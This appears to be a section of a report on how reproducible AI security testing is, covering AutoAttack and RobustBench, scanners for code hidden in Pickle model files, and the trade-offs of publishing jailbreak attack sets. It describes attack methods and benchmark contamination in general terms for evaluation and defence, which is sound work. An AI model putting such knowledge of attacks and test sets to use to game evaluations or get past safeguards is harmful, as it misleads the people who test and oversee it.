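Here $\eta$ is the step size, and *P* moves the image back within the permitted distance of the original. The attack can fail because of a poorly chosen step size or the usual measure of error, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. If the classifier is almost certain of that label, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The attack then stops changing the image, which makes the defence look strong.

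AutoAttack adjusts the step size automatically and adds a different measure of error:

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the highest logit among the incorrect labels minus the correct label's logit, and the denominator is the highest logit overall minus the third-highest. If the logits are 8, 6 and 2 and the first label is correct, the result is −1/3. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the result, so overconfidence alone can't block the attack.

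The program combines two attacks of this kind with two that work differently, one of which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the classifier resists all four. One defended classifier was 80% accurate under the attack with the usual measure of error, 41% accurate under the attack with a version of the new measure, and 40% accurate under all four together.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers without built-in randomness, and 48 did worse than their original papers had reported. Accuracy under attack was more than 10 percentage points below the reported figure for 13 of them, and more than 30 points below for eight. One classifier's accuracy fell from a reported 64% to zero. Some of the original figures came from part of the test images, so sampling may account for differences of a point or two, but not for drops of 30 points.

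They also tested randomised defences, averaging the results of five runs. The measured accuracy was lower than the published figure every time. One defence's accuracy was 18.2%, against a reported 40.8%. The standard deviation between runs was less than one percentage point, so an unlucky run doesn't explain the difference.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It covers more than 120 models, and an accompanying library lets anyone download over 80 of them. The leaderboard shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known accuracy (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). Readers can compare models like for like using the AutoAttack figure, while the best known accuracy can take account of stronger attacks discovered later.

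That second figure matters because Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and a good score doesn't prove that a fifth attack would fail. The 2022 paper tries to improve on their manual selection with a program that chooses the attacks automatically. Researchers still use the original AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, ran it on 1,024 images per model and cites its fixed settings and variety of attacks as reasons for its popularity. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind but criticises it for leaving out undefended models. Without them, a reader can't see how much a defence reduces ordinary accuracy.

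Several conditions that made AutoAttack possible do not hold for language models. An adversarial image is easy to verify, because anyone with the classifier can check that the label changed and measure how far the image is from the original. A jailbreak needs a judge to decide whether it succeeded, and there is no agreed limit on what an attacker may write. Many of the most widely used models are also available only through an API. A shared attack program for language models would still be useful, but its scores, unlike AutoAttack's, would depend on the judge and the date of the test.

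### Scanners of model files

Some security tests of AI products can be repeated exactly. Some model file formats, including Python's Pickle, can run hidden code when the file is loaded. Scanners look for this code without running the model, so their results are as repeatable as those of other static scanners.

*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source scanners on 170 files. The team recorded a hash of every file, fixed the scanner versions, worked offline, and published the raw output of all 510 runs along with the reviewed verdicts. Another team can therefore recompute every total and repeat the scans.

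The raw results are more informative than an accuracy figure. ModelScan reached a verdict on only 67 of the 135 groups of related files with a known answer, but all 67 verdicts were correct. ModelAudit flagged all 70 malicious groups, but also 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Lan and colleagues point out that the flagged harmless files used features that could run code, so a company that bans those features might want the warnings. Using a fixed set of files makes the verdicts repeatable, but people can still disagree about which verdicts are correct.

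Scan times are harder to reproduce because the researchers didn't record the processor, memory or storage they used. ModelScan typically took 14 seconds per file, but on a much slower computer, some scans could exceed the 60-second limit and end without a verdict. The files are synthetic, so an exact rerun is weak evidence of how the scanners would handle malicious files from real attackers.

### How much to publish

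The three checks need different material, so a tester can publish the material for some checks and withhold the rest. A table of verdicts is usually safe to release, even if it covers thousands of attempts, because it contains no attack text. Saved replies may contain dangerous instructions or personal data. The attacks are the most sensitive material because they may still work.

Lempinen and colleagues defend publishing attack tools. They argue that if researchers stopped, system security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated tools. This is a good reason to publish methods and harnesses, but a weaker one for releasing every working prompt at once. They also recommend telling the vendor well before publication so that it can fix the flaw. That works for a hosted product, but people who have already downloaded an open-weight model may keep using the vulnerable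 copy.

Publishing an attack set also makes it go out of date sooner. Developers may train on it by accident when they collect it along with other web pages. The published attacks then succeed less often, even though unpublished attacks may work as well as before.

A tester can check whether a model has adapted to published attacks by dividing a new set of attacks at random, publishing one half and keeping the other private. Suppose a year later 4 of the 200 public attacks succeed against a new model, compared with 24 of the 200 private ones. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials, so the model has probably adapted to the public half. The private rate is then the better estimate for new attacks of the same kind.

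| Approach | Who can rerun the attacks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone | Attackers can use the set, and its scores lose meaning as developers adapt to it |
| Staged release | The vendor first, then selected researchers, then everyone | Outsiders have to wait, and some copies of the model may never be repaired |
| Private test set | Only its owner | Readers have to trust the owner's attacks, judge and arithmetic |
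| Third-party access | An outside team that the developer admits | The developer may choose the team and restrict what it publishes |

A private set of attacks can also leak during testing, because the provider of a hosted model receives every prompt and could keep them for training. The tester needs an agreement that forbids this, or a copy of the model that she can run herself. The owner of the set can publish its hash before the first test, and the set itself when a new one replaces it. Outsiders can then confirm that nobody changed the attacks, and can rejudge the old replies if the owner kept them.

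Third-party access is the only approach in the table that lets an outsider test a closed product with attacks that remain secret. The outside team can test a fixed snapshot, see the system prompt and read complete traces. This is better evidence than a public score for a release decision with serious consequences, provided the contract lets the team report unfavourable results. A public set is cheaper and usually good enough for comparing two versions of an ordinary chatbot.

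Anyone who reruns published code also takes a security risk. Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, scanned the code released with 1,388 papers from four leading security conferences. The scan flagged possible unsafe loading of untrusted data in 611 of these releases. Many such warnings are harmless in context, and the researchers judged only 45% of the findings they reviewed to be relevant to security. The conferences' own reviews mainly check that released code works and reproduces the results, so a tester should run the code in an isolated environment without real passwords or customer data.

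### When the tool's owner sells the tested model

Several companies that maintain testing tools also make models. OpenAI owns promptfoo, Microsoft maintains PyRIT, and NVIDIA maintains garak and makes the Nemotron models in the AVISE test. Such a company could favour its own models without altering any results. It could choose default attacks that its models already resist, or use a judge that is lenient towards their style of refusal. It could also train its models on new attacks before competitors see them.

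Ownership alone isn't evidence that any of this has happened, and model makers have good reasons to build such tools. Open code also makes some kinds of bias easier to find, because a tester can compare the default attacks and scoring rules before and after a change of owner. If the new defaults look worse, she can keep using the older version. She can't inspect what the owner trained its models on, so new attacks from an unconnected source are a better way to test for the effects of that training.

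The judge needs a separate check. In the AVISE test, Ministral 3 3B judged the replies of Ministral 3 14B, a larger model from the same family, so it could have been lenient. The published verdicts show no leniency in the adapted condition, where the judge and the human reviewers agreed on all 25 cases. Readers could not have checked this without the human verdicts.

Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, set a useful example for independent checks when they tested scanners including Promptfoo's ModelAudit. They published the files and the raw output, so Promptfoo can dispute any of the 60 false alarms by pointing to a specific file. A customer comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's could likewise ask for the promptfoo configuration, every verdict, and a sample of replies from both models, judged by people who have no stake in either company and don't know which model wrote each reply.
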